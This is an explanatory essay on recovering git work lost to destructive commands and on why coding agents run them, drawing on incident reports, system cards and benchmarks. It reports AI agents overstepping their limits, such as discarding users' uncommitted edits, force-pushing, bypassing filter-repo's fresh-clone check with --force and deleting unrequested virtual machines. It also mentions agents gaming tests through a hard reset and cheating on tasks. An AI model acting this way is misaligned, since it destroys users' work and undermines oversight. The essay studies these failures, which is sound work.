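HEAD's reflog still lists a deleted branch's commits if someone had checked them out. `git branch -D` also prints the hash of the branch's last commit, for example `Deleted branch harbours (was c5e91ab)`. If an agent ran the command, that line is probably in its session record.

### The staged fix

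jpaul.me says that the reflog can't bring back uncommitted edits because no object exists to recover. That is true of edits nobody staged. But when Ines ran `git add tides.py`, git stored the file's contents as a blob, an object that holds the contents of one file. The reset removed the staging area's reference to this blob and left the blob itself in place. `git fsck`, a command that checks the repository for damage, can find it:

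```
$ git fsck --lost-found
Checking object directories: 100% (256/256), done.
dangling blob 4f07d9e26a1b83c5d0e7f29413ac58b67092edf1
```

A dangling object is one that nothing else refers to. `git fsck --lost-found` lists these objects and, according to Git's manual page for `fsck`, writes the contents of each dangling blob to a file in `.git/lost-found/other/`. Luzzara writes in *docs* that the flag makes `fsck` ignore the reflog, so the list would also include commit C if Ines had not already put it on the branch `rescue`. The command also finds a lost commit after someone has deleted the reflog.

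The blob has no file name. The name was in the staging area, which the reset overwrote, so Ines has to search for text she remembers. She knows that her fix used Python's `round` function:

```
$ grep -l "round(" .git/lost-found/other/*
.git/lost-found/other/4f07d9e26a1b83c5d0e7f29413ac58b67092edf1
$ diff tides.py .git/lost-found/other/4f07d9e2*
14c14
< return int(height * 100) / 100
---
> return round(height, 2)
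```

The comparison shows the old line and the corrected one. She can now switch to `rescue`, copy the recovered file over `tides.py` and commit it.

Every `git add` of a changed file stores another version, so a busy repository has many dangling blobs. That makes the search longer, but an earlier version of a file may survive even if the latest one doesn't. If Ines had staged `README.md` at lunchtime and then continued writing, she could recover the lunchtime text. Linked worktrees share the main repository's object store, so anything Gaubert had staged in his 29 deleted worktrees would also have remained there for a while, though he doesn't say in his post whether he had staged anything.

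### A dropped stash

A stash entry is a commit that no branch includes, so dropping it leaves an unreachable commit, one that no branch, tag or other reference leads to. Git prints its hash at the moment of the drop. Baeldung shows the line as it appears after `git stash pop`, and `git stash drop` prints the same kind of line:

```
Dropped refs/stash@{0} (91bc6e0d27f4a358ce10b97d5a6482f3e80d1c4b)
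```

`git stash branch rescue-stash 91bc6e0` uses the hash to create a branch at the commit where Ines made the stash, then applies the stashed edits there. It also restores untracked files if the stash included them.

When nobody has the hash, the examples in Git's manual page for stash give a command that searches for it:

```
git fsck --unreachable |
grep commit | cut -d\  -f3 |
xargs git log --merges --no-walk --grep=WIP
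```

The command lists unreachable commits that have more than one parent and "WIP" in their message. Git records a stash as a commit with at least two parents and labels it "WIP on" followed by the branch name. If the agent gave the stash its own message, that label is missing, so Ines would need to leave out `--grep=WIP`.

### How long git keeps lost objects

Git's garbage collection, `git gc`, deletes old reflog entries and unreachable objects. By default, Git's manual page for `gc` says, it removes reflog entries after 90 days, or after 30 days if their commits are no longer reachable from the current tip. It deletes unreachable objects only if they are more than two weeks old. (The handbook says "a few months", but the manual page documents the actual setting.)

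After a period ends, the data stays in the repository until git next runs the collection. Git starts one automatically when the repository contains roughly 6,700 loose objects (objects stored as separate files) or more than 50 packs (files that hold many objects each). A small project like Ines's may not reach either number for months. In newer versions the wait may be longer still. According to GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026), `git maintenance run` now combines packs step by step by default, and runs a full collection only when it would merge the whole repository into one pack.

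The two weeks count from when git last wrote the object, not from the loss. If Ines staged her fix three weeks ago and the agent resets it today, the next garbage collection can delete it today. The same is true of a month-old stash once somebody drops it. Commit C lasts longer, even if Ines never puts it on a branch, because the reset recorded it in a new reflog entry, which protects it for 30 days.

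Running `git gc --prune=now` removes the two-week grace period. If someone runs it before Ines has rescued anything, it immediately deletes the staged fix and any dropped stash, but keeps commit C because garbage collection preserves commits listed in the reflog. It deletes C only if someone has first emptied the reflog with a command such as `git reflog expire --expire=now --all`. People run the two commands together to shrink a repository or remove a leaked password from it, and afterwards the deleted work can't be recovered with the reflog or `fsck`.

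### Sources outside git

The paragraph in `README.md`, `test_tides.py` and `settings.env` were never in git, so Ines has to look for copies made by other programs.

The editor is the best place to start, because some editors save their own copy of a file each time the user saves it. The Cursor user who lost hours of work to a hard reset recovered it this way. These copies may lack text that another program wrote, however, and the user who lost the bibliography entries found nothing there.

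A system backup holds files as they were when it last ran. An hourly backup might have most of Ines's paragraph, but a nightly one would have none of it. `settings.env` is more likely to be recoverable, because she hasn't changed it for weeks and any recent backup that covers the folder will have the current version. If no such backup exists, she can ask the tide service for a new password.

Lost work can sometimes be recovered from the agent's session log, which is easy to overlook. Claude Code logs the full text of files the model writes, the edits it makes and the contents of files it reads. If the agent read `README.md` after Ines added the paragraph, the paragraph is in the log. If the agent ran `git diff` before the destructive command, as agents often do before a commit, the log also contains her unstaged edits as a patch, which she can extract and apply with `git apply`. The output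 of `git status` contains only file names. Claude Code stores these logs outside the project folder, so she should copy them separately.

### The rewrite that changed the backup too

*How I recovered code that Claude lost*, by buildersitch, describes a case in which the agent's log was the only source left to recover from. Buildersitch had asked Claude Code to remove a file from a project's entire history. The agent created a branch called `backup/pre-history-rewrite`, then ran `git filter-repo`, a separate tool for rewriting history. It combined options that removed files with options that ran a script on every commit, without checking how the two would interact. Afterwards the project had 7 commits instead of the roughly 32 the agent had expected, and its tests no longer ran.

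The backup branch would have kept the old commits reachable after a reset or a rebase, because those commands move only one branch. But `filter-repo` rewrites the history of every branch by default, so `main` and the backup, which had pointed to the same old commit, both moved to the same new one. The tool then emptied the reflog and ran the garbage collector, which deleted the old commits from the disk.

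`filter-repo` normally guards against this by stopping unless it is running in a fresh clone, since the original then still exists somewhere else. The agent skipped the check with `--force`, and the author had never pushed the project to GitHub, so no other copy existed. A backup has to be outside the repository to survive such a rewrite. It can be a copied folder, a clone, or a `git bundle`, which packs a repository's commits into a single file.

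The author spent a few hours guiding an agent through the logs to recover the files. Replaying every recorded write and edit in order wasn't enough, because the logs lacked changes made by hand in another editor and files generated by shell commands, such as `go.mod`, which a project written in Go needs to build. The snapshots that Claude Code saves for its rewind feature were incomplete, and the recorded reads covered only some of the files. Combining the replayed changes, snapshots and reads restored most files in full, but without their history.

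The author then spent three days on a tool that also replays the logged git commands. Claude reads the commands in batches and selects which to run again, in whole or in part. The author tested the tool three times on each of three projects whose original history still existed, and eight of the nine runs reproduced the files exactly. The commit hashes also matched if the author name and time zone were the same. The other run failed because there was too much material for the model to take in at once. These are the author's own results, and the method works only for projects that Claude Code built from start to finish. In a folder like Ines's, where a person does much of the typing, the log would have large gaps.

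### Leaving the recovery to an agent

Agents can do this work, and in the Karakun case the agent restored both emptied branches from full clones. Finding a lost commit seems to be easier for them than putting it back. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training small models to use a terminal. In one of its test tasks, `fix-git`, a user has switched to `master` and can't find some recent changes, and the agent has to find them and merge them into `master`. The changes are in a commit made on a detached HEAD, so no branch includes it.

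Agents from every training method found the commit with `git reflog`, usually within a few steps. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained with one standard method failed the task in all 16 attempts. Two attempts got as far as merging, then lost their progress by getting stuck in a pager (a program that shows long output one screen at a time and waits for a key) or by rewriting a whole file incorrectly. When the method also trained the model to predict the terminal's output, some attempts succeeded. In one of these, after several failed commands, the agent re-entered the changes by hand and committed them.

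An 8-billion-parameter model is far weaker than those in current coding agents, so its failures are weak evidence of how often Claude Code or Codex would fail. The task also scores the agent on the final state it leaves. One attempt passed by running `git reset --hard`, which would have deleted any uncommitted edits in a folder that a person was also using.

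## Why do agents run these commands?

The agent that passed `fix-git` with a hard reset put nobody's unfinished work at risk, but agents run the same command in folders that contain such work, like Ines's. Several explanations are plausible, and most of the reported losses fit more than one. They cover only commands that the model chose, so they don't apply to the loss in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, which Cursor's staff attributed to a bug in the editor.

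Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may take more initiative than the user wanted, misjudge what a command affects, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice, and none of the git losses described so far involved planted instructions. The rest of this section therefore covers possible explanations for the other two, excess initiative and honest mistakes.

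### Edits the agent did not expect

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a rollout. A rollout is one complete run of a model on a task, in training or in a test. OpenAI describes no particular run, but in Ines's repository one might go like this:

1. Ines has committed all her work. She asks the agent to make the program accept harbour names in lower case. The agent runs `git status`, sees a clean working tree and starts editing `tides.py`.
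2. While it works, Ines writes a new paragraph in `README.md` and saves the file.
3. The agent finishes, the tests pass, and it runs `git diff` to check its changes before reporting back. The output shows changes in two files, but the agent edited only one.
4. Nothing in the diff identifies who wrote the paragraph, because git records an author for a commit and not for an edit on disk. It could be Ines's work, the output of a script, or a side effect of something the agent did.
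5. The request didn't mention `README.md`, so the paragraph looks out of place. The agent runs `git restore README.md`.
6. A second `git diff` shows only the change to `tides.py`. The agent reports a small, tidy change, and the paragraph is gone.

Apart from the fifth step, this is good practice. Programmers also check their diff and remove unrelated changes before they hand work over. The mistake is deleting a change of unknown origin without asking about it.

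OpenAI's observation carries weight because the company can see far more runs than any forum user. But the system card gives no rate and doesn't explain how OpenAI counted. If a command counted as destructive only when it removed somebody's data, part of the increase in runs with user edits would be automatic, since a run without them has less to destroy. The observation also doesn't explain why the agent ran the restore. The agent may have mistaken the edits for its own error, or the edits may have blocked its next step.

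A related experiment suggests that some agents treat unexpected code as an error to correct. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents projects in which AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, contradicted working code. Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex, rewrote the existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines from 9 files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote existing code in this experiment. The experiment is only an analogy for the git cases, because the agents had a written instruction that favoured the change.

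People who build harnesses evidently expect the problem. The prompt printed in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tells the model to investigate unfamiliar files and branches before deleting them, because they "may represent the user's in-progress work". The warning shows that its writers were worried about agents deleting such work, but not how often this happens.

### Undoing its own mistakes

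Suppose the agent renames a variable with a bulk text replacement that also changes words in `README.md` and breaks the tests. This time, Ines had already made a rounding fix and written a paragraph without committing either. The agent needs to restore the last commit plus those edits, but git has no name for that combination. The last commit is easier to restore because it is named `HEAD`, and `git status` prints "nothing to commit, working tree clean" when the files match it. Running `git checkout HEAD -- .` reliably removes the agent's mistakes, but it also removes Ines's edits.

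To remove only its own changes, the agent would have to reverse them one at a time. This is easy after two small edits but hard after a bulk replacement, because the replacement leaves no list of the places it changed. The agent could solve this with a snapshot from `git stash create`, which saves the current state of the tracked files as a commit and prints its hash without altering any files. But it would have to run the command before making the mistake, when there is no obvious need for it.

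This explanation fits the Composer-1 case, in which the agent edited files without permission and then ran `git checkout HEAD --` on those files. The order of the actions is good evidence because it doesn't depend on what the agent said later.

*Antigravity is ....., pretends it panics*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, offers weaker evidence. The agent had run `git checkout` and marked the command as safe to run without approval. When the user asked about it, the agent replied that it had been "trying to quickly undo my own bad code generation". That explanation is plausible, but a model can write a plausible explanation without any record of what led to the command, and this one was answering an angry user.

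Training data may also favour the hard reset. The blogger at adamj.eu recalls that many beginner references covered only two ways to undo a commit, `git reset --soft` and `git reset --hard`, and learned of `--keep` only while researching a book on git. A model trained on those references would have had far more examples of the destructive `--hard` than of the safer `--keep`. This is an inference about training data, and it can't explain why an agent sets out to undo uncommitted edits, which `--keep` doesn't do.

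### Obstacles that one command removes

Git often stops a command to protect somebody's work. If commit C had also changed `README.md`, `git checkout main` would fail because of Ines's paragraph:

```
error: Your local changes to the following files would be overwritten by checkout:
        README.md
Please commit your changes or stash them before you switch branches.
Aborting
```

A merge that git can't complete by itself ends with these lines:

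```
CONFLICT (content): Merge conflict in tides.py
Automatic merge failed; fix conflicts and then commit the result.
```

And if a colleague has pushed to `main` first, git rejects Ines's push with a hint:

```
 ! [rejected]        main -> main (fetch first)
hint: Updates were rejected because the remote contains work that you do not
hint: have locally. This is usually caused by another repository pushing to
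hint: the same ref. If you want to integrate the remote changes, use
hint: 'git pull' before pushing again.
```

All three messages recommend a safe next step, and none mentions force. But the safe steps can lead to more work. For example, a pull may produce a conflict, which the agent can resolve only by understanding both sides. `git checkout -f main`, `git reset --hard` and `git push --force` each get past the error immediately, so the agent can carry on with its task.

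Some of git's other messages print the destructive command themselves. Whenever there are unstaged changes, `git status` includes this hint:

```
(use "git restore <file>..." to discard changes in working directory)
```

Agents run `git status` constantly, and its output includes the command that would delete Ines's paragraph, so that command is often among the last things they have read. When `git branch -d` fails on an unmerged branch, git prints the `-D` command that would delete it anyway. When `git worktree remove` fails because a worktree contains modified or untracked files, the error message ends with "use --force to delete it", the flag that deleted Gaubert's unfinished work. If an untracked file blocks a branch switch, git prints an instruction to "move or remove" it.

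Several cases fit this explanation. *Cursor deleting critical files on remote pi by git commands*, the report of the stashed credential files, calls `git stash -u` "the tempting fix" when a push needs a clean working tree. Git itself recommends stashing when a branch switch is blocked, so only the added `-u` departed from standard advice. When `--force-with-lease` failed, the Karakun agent used plain `--force` instead. Anthropic describes an agent that retried a failed deployment with a flag that skips verification.

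These cases show that agents can run forceful commands after hitting an obstacle, but not how often they do, because people have little reason to write a post about an agent that pulls and merges without trouble. Agents can also resolve conflicts carefully. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about coding agents, often gives them merge conflicts and reports that they can work out the intent of the new code and combine the two sides, even in very tangled cases. But in his examples, resolving the conflict is the task, and an agent that runs into one while doing something else has less reason to spend effort on it.

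### Requests that don't say how much to delete

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex gives "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" as simple instructions that can conceal dangerous operations, including `git clean -xfd`, `git reset --hard` and a force-push. Because `clean` and `reset` are also git commands, agents may be more likely to interpret the instructions destructively. Only some interpretations would destroy work. In Ines's repository, "clean the folder" could mean deleting compiled output or deleting everything git doesn't track, and "reset the branch" could mean unstaging a file, dropping commit C or matching the server.

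In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

Experimental evidence suggests that a clearer request reduces such overreach. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would go out of bounds on tasks they could complete without doing so. In one task, agents received a casual request to tidy up a folder containing two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of some production passwords. Of the four agents whose results the paper shows, three deleted `.env.old`.

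To isolate the effect of the wording, they ran Claude Code with three models on two versions of 76 tasks. The versions were identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. Without that paragraph, the share of runs with an out-of-bounds action rose from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

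Only the wording changed, so it caused the difference, but the usual size of the effect is uncertain. The 76 tasks were hand-picked. When Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the tasks at random, the effect for GLM-4.6 fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The MiniMax figure was also unstable, at 6.6% in one repetition and 21.1% in another. The study also counted actions other than git commands, such as copying passwords and changing settings, and its main results don't report git commands separately.

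### Reading permission into instructions

Some agents do more than the user asked, even when the request is clear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) attributes misbehaviour in coding work to overeagerness to finish the task and to reading the user's instructions too permissively, which it describes as "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

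The system card gives an example of this from OpenAI's own staff. A user authorised the model GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7, killed the processes running on them and force-removed their worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped when the user objected.

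The request wasn't vague, because it named the machines. Nobody had prohibited deleting the others, but if that counted as permission, almost anything would be allowed. The case also began with an obstacle, the missing names, so it supports two explanations. Anthropic reports a very similar case, in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it.

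OpenAI also measured whether the problem was growing. It had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the opening parts of the same coding sessions from inside the company. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so no command changed anything real. A monitor graded the severity of the last turn, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to. Monitoring of real use inside OpenAI showed increases of a similar size, though OpenAI says the absolute rates remain low.

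The simulation was fairly realistic. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, where perfect imitation would give 50%. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI staff use a lot, and says that prompts urging the model to persist can make the problem worse. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that the later GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, but that comparison covers web browsing and office work, not git.

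An agent can also treat a user's question as an instruction. In the report *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, the user reread the question afterwards and found no hint of a request to run anything.

How often agents overreach depends considerably on the harness, as well as on how the model reads instructions. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four harnesses with five models on 10,000 harmless requests, and 19.51% of the runs overreached. The method deliberately steered towards tasks likely to cause trouble, so this figure is not an estimate of everyday risk. The choice of harness explained 56% of the variation in overreach between harness-model combinations, the choice of model 21%, and the particular pairing the rest.

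It is less clear which harnesses are safer. In the earlier benchmark by Qu and colleagues, OpenHands had the lowest rates of overreach, between 0.2% and 4.5%, and Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, compared with 27.7% in Claude Code. In *SNARE*, OpenHands had the highest average, 36.16%. *SNARE* also counts any file the agent adds or deletes without being asked, and a larger share of its runs use the tasks that most often provoke overreach. Those differences may account for much of the reversal. Either way, the choice of model alone leaves much of the overreach unexplained.

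### Losing track of whose edits are whose

In the run with Ines's paragraph, the agent could in principle have worked out that the edit wasn't its own, because its context (the text the model works from) still contained every edit it had made. In two situations, an agent can't rely on its context for this.

One cause is a working tree shared by several agents, as in *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*. Each agent knows only its own edits, so it can't tell another agent's work from the user's and can mistake either for leftover changes that are safe to discard. Anthropic counts this kind of error among honest mistakes, and gives the example of an agent that wrongly believes a branch is its own.

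The other is compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches the limit, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. The summary may omit which files the agent changed, or the user's instruction to leave `README.md` alone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested what happens to such instructions. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in all 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the lost instruction explains much of the effect but not all.

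In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents exceeded their limits in up to 87% of runs when the summary left those limits out, but never when the summary preserved them. In one example, the summary kept the goal of restoring a service and the version to go back to, but omitted the requirement to wait for someone's approval.

Estimates of how often summaries lose instructions depend on what researchers count. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction preserved 81% of the user's constraints in 44 real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues found that no method preserved more than 28.6% of the constraints in a set drawn from GitHub issues. The 81% includes descriptions of what to build, which tend to survive. Instructions about how to work and what not to do, such as "don't touch my edits", disappeared about six times as often.

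A summary can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that after compaction an agent can't distinguish what it observed from what the summariser inferred. In 29 of the 35 failed runs the paper analyses, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary. If a summary described Ines's paragraph as "leftover test text", the agent would have no reason to doubt that description.

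None of these four studies tests whether an agent remembers which edits are its own, so the evidence for git is indirect. Compaction also can't explain a loss that happens before the first summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, agents sometimes cheated on their tasks, and the cheating began before any compaction. Anyone investigating a lost edit can check the session log to see whether the loss also came before compaction.

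### Practice in disposable repositories

This last explanation is a conjecture. Developers improve coding models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. If each attempt starts from a fresh copy of a repository, which the developer discards afterwards, the copy contains no user's uncommitted work, and `git reset --hard` discards only the agent's own edits. An attempt that uses the command to undo a bad edit may then succeed where another fails. A model trained this way would learn that the command is useful, but not that it can destroy a user's work.

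Agents may run these commands because training doesn't penalize them for it, but the evidence comes mostly from how researchers test agents, not from how developers train them. In *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), every test run starts in a sandbox repository from which the experimenters have removed the correct fix and all later commits, so that the agent can't look up the answer. Qu and colleagues note that tests of coding ability check only whether the agent solved the task, so an agent can delete a user's passwords and still get full marks. If training uses similar repositories and scores, it doesn't penalize a careless reset either. To address the problem in GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during training, which suggests that earlier training had no such user.

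There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. Human programmers use hard resets too and recommend them to one another, so a model could pick up the habit from their writing alone. GPT-5.6 Sol also overreached with virtual machines and stored credentials, which suggests a broader cause than a lesson learned about resets.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The paired design of Qu and colleagues would work well for git. Every run would start with the same repository and task, and the two versions would differ in one respect. Researchers would count every restore, forced switch, hard reset, clean and force-push, including those that destroy nothing, which would avoid the counting problem in OpenAI's observation.

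| Difference between the two versions | Explanation it tests | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's edit appears during the run, or is there from the start | Unexpected edits | More restores when it appears during the run |
| The agent has a named snapshot of the starting state, or has none | Undoing mistakes | Fewer resets to `HEAD` with the snapshot |
| The user's edits block a branch switch, or don't | Obstacles | More forced switches when they block it |
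| The request says "clean the folder", or lists the files to delete | Vague requests | More deletions of other files after the vague request |
| The diff labels each change with its author, or doesn't | Confusion about ownership | Fewer losses with the labels |
| The harness has compacted the session, or hasn't | Lost context | More losses after compaction |

The labelled diff would be especially informative. If an agent deletes a paragraph clearly marked as Ines's, it can't have mistaken the paragraph for its own, so it more likely read its instructions permissively. It would also be easy to test whether git's hints influence the agent, because setting `advice.statusHints` to false removes them from `git status`.

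Researchers could also read the reasoning that the model writes before each command, which might show whether the agent considered that the edits could be someone else's. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol describes planned deletions and reversions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, which makes them easier to detect. Researchers would still need to check the reasoning against the paired runs, since a stated reason may not be the real one.

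Testing the conjecture about disposable repositories requires access to a model's training. A developer could save copies of a model at several points during reinforcement learning in clean repositories, then give each copy the same task in a folder with a user's uncommitted edits. If later copies ran destructive commands more often than earlier ones, that would support the conjecture. To rule out a general effect of more training, the developer would also need to train a second model on the same tasks with hard resets disabled.

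## Has training taught agents to leave a user's changes alone?

Training has partly taught agents to leave a user's changes alone. Since 2025, OpenAI has trained its coding models to keep edits that a user makes while they work, and the models now overwrite such edits less often in the company's own tests. They do much worse when asked to undo their own changes. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, kept the user's work in only 57% of those tests. It is also unclear from the scores how much of the improvement came from training, because for earlier models OpenAI combined the training with cautious written instructions.

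### Rewarding an agent for keeping edits

To stop its models destroying data when they met a user's edits, OpenAI put such edits into reinforcement learning. The simulated user who made them already appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), two releases before GPT-5.3-Codex. In Ines's project, one attempt might go like this:

1. The model starts with a copy of the tide program and a request to accept harbour names in lower case.
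2. While it edits `tides.py`, the simulated user corrects the rounding error in the same file.
3. The model runs `git diff` and finds a changed line that it didn't write.
4. It either works around the correction or reverts it.
5. If the correction survives to the end of the rollout, the model receives a reward.

OpenAI doesn't say how the simulated user chose its edits, or how the company balanced the reward for protecting them against the reward for completing the task. The balance matters because a model could protect every edit by doing nothing. The description covers only edits made during the rollout, which are a somewhat different case from work that was already in the folder, like the bibliography entries that a Cursor agent deleted.

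OpenAI built a test called destructive action avoidance to check the training. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.75 (higher is better), compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 0.76.

These gains are weak evidence that the simulated user helped. The score had already risen by 0.04 between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex, and OpenAI doesn't mention a simulated user for either model. The next rise, 0.05, was hardly larger. Successive models also differ in many other ways, so isolating the effect would require training the same model twice, with and without the conflicting edits.

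### Undoing only the agent's own work

Leaving an edit alone is easier than removing the changes around it. Suppose the agent has spent two hours adding a choice between metres and feet, and Ines decides she doesn't want it. Meanwhile she has corrected the rounding in `tides.py`. The command `git diff -U0 tides.py`, which leaves out unchanged lines, might now end like this:

```
@@ -3,0 +4 @@
+import units
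@@ -14 +15 @@
-    return int(height * 100) / 100
+    return round(height, 2)
```

The agent added the import, and Ines changed the return line. Restoring the whole file would remove both changes. If the agent had saved a patch of its own edits, `git apply -R` could reverse them and leave Ines's correction in place. Without a patch, the agent has to pick out its own lines by hand.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says the company trained its agents to do this. They had to revert their own changes after long rollouts while protecting "implicit, simulated user work", which presumably means edits that nobody had pointed out as the user's. OpenAI then measured the skill on difficult examples from long rollouts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the results for four models, shown here with the avoidance scores:

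| Model | Destructive action avoidance | User work preserved | Perfect reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

OpenAI doesn't define the last two measures. Each is probably a share of runs, and a perfect reversion probably removes all of the agent's changes and none of the user's. If so, an agent that kept Ines's rounding correction but forgot to remove `import units` would count under "user work preserved" but not under "perfect reversion".

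On that reading, when GPT-5.4 Thinking kept the user's work, it completed the undo perfectly in about a third of runs, compared with about nine tenths for GPT-5.5. Almost all of GPT-5.5's improvement was in clearing away the agent's own leftovers. The share of runs where the user lost something fell only from 47% to 43%.

The larger change for users came with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first model for which OpenAI describes this training. Its "user work preserved" score rose from 0.08 to 0.53, while the avoidance score hardly changed. This is the best evidence in the series that training can teach an agent to tell its own edits from the user's. But the test closely resembles the training, so the improvement may be smaller in folders and requests that look different.

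### How GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 and 0.08

GPT-5.3-Codex did well on avoidance and very badly on reversion. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the most likely reason is that the tests require different skills. In the avoidance test, the agent is working on another task and can often pass by not touching changes it doesn't recognise, which is what the simulated user had rewarded. In the reversion test, the agent has been asked to undo changes, so it would fail if it left everything alone. It has to remember what it did over a long rollout, possibly after compaction has removed part of the record.

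The request may also make the agent less cautious. After Ines says "undo what you did", `git restore .` looks authorised, and it does remove the unwanted feature, but it would also delete her correction. A model that has learned not to revert files on its own initiative may not be as careful when she asks it to undo something.

That explains a large gap between the scores, but not why GPT-5.3-Codex preserved less user work than GPT-5.2-Codex. The difference could be chance if the test was small, or it could come from how OpenAI chose the examples. For its content-safety tests, OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly. If it similarly drew the reversion examples from GPT-5.3-Codex's failures, that model would score close to zero even if it usually did better.

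GPT-5.3-Codex had a better avoidance score than GPT-5.4 Thinking but was far worse at undoing changes when asked, so the avoidance score alone is a poor basis for choosing between them.

### Removing the cautious prompt

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had evaluated and deployed earlier models with extra prompts meant to stop them from overwriting users' work. The high avoidance scores therefore reflect both the model and its prompt. OpenAI doesn't say which models had these prompts, so the prompts could account for part of the increase from 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

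OpenAI tried to train the caution into GPT-5.6 so that it could work more independently without the extra prompting. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three versions, scored 0.83 on avoidance, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. The smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73.

OpenAI also reported a combined score, which counts a run only if the agent protected the edits and completed the task correctly. It guards against the agent that protects everything by doing nothing. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44, and OpenAI describes Sol as matching its predecessor. But the two models failed in different ways. If both scores come from the same runs, subtracting one from the other gives three outcomes:

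| Model | User's edits overwritten | Edits kept, task not completed | Edits kept, task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19% | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27% | 41% | 32% |

Sol overwrote the user's edits in about one run in six, and GPT-5.5 in about one in eight. The combined score gives overwriting edits the same weight as leaving a task unfinished, even though Ines can see and repair an unfinished task but may never recover an overwritten paragraph.

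This comparison doesn't establish that training works less well than prompting, because OpenAI doesn't say whether it gave GPT-5.5 the cautious prompt. If it did, Sol came close to the old score without the prompt, which is a success for the training. If it didn't, Sol was a little worse at protecting edits. Running both models with and without the prompt would show which is true.

### Comparing scores from different system cards

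GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 on avoidance in the April card and 0.88 in the July card. OpenAI says it takes comparison values from recent snapshots of its models, which may differ from the versions it tested at launch.

The test may have changed as well. In 2025, OpenAI described it as measuring whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. By July 2026, OpenAI described it as measuring whether a model completes tasks without overwriting changes and data that OpenAI had "adversarially injected" into them. The later description could be a fuller account of the same test or could refer to a harder version. GPT-5.2-Codex scores 0.76 in both the December 2025 and April 2026 cards, which is some evidence that the test didn't change between them, although OpenAI may have copied the old figure without repeating the test.

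Small differences may also be noise, because OpenAI doesn't report how many runs produced these scores. The standard error of a score *p* over *n* independent runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 100 runs per model, the drop from 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.83 for Sol would have a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the drop itself. With 1,000 runs per model, the standard error would be about 0.016, and the drop would be hard to attribute to chance. The rise in preserved work from 0.08 to 0.53 would be convincing in either case.

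### Replaying sessions that ended in destruction

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, lists two dedicated evaluations of destructive or reckless actions taken in pursuit of a user's goals. One uses a synthetic backend, and the other resamples transcripts of real failures from Claude Code.

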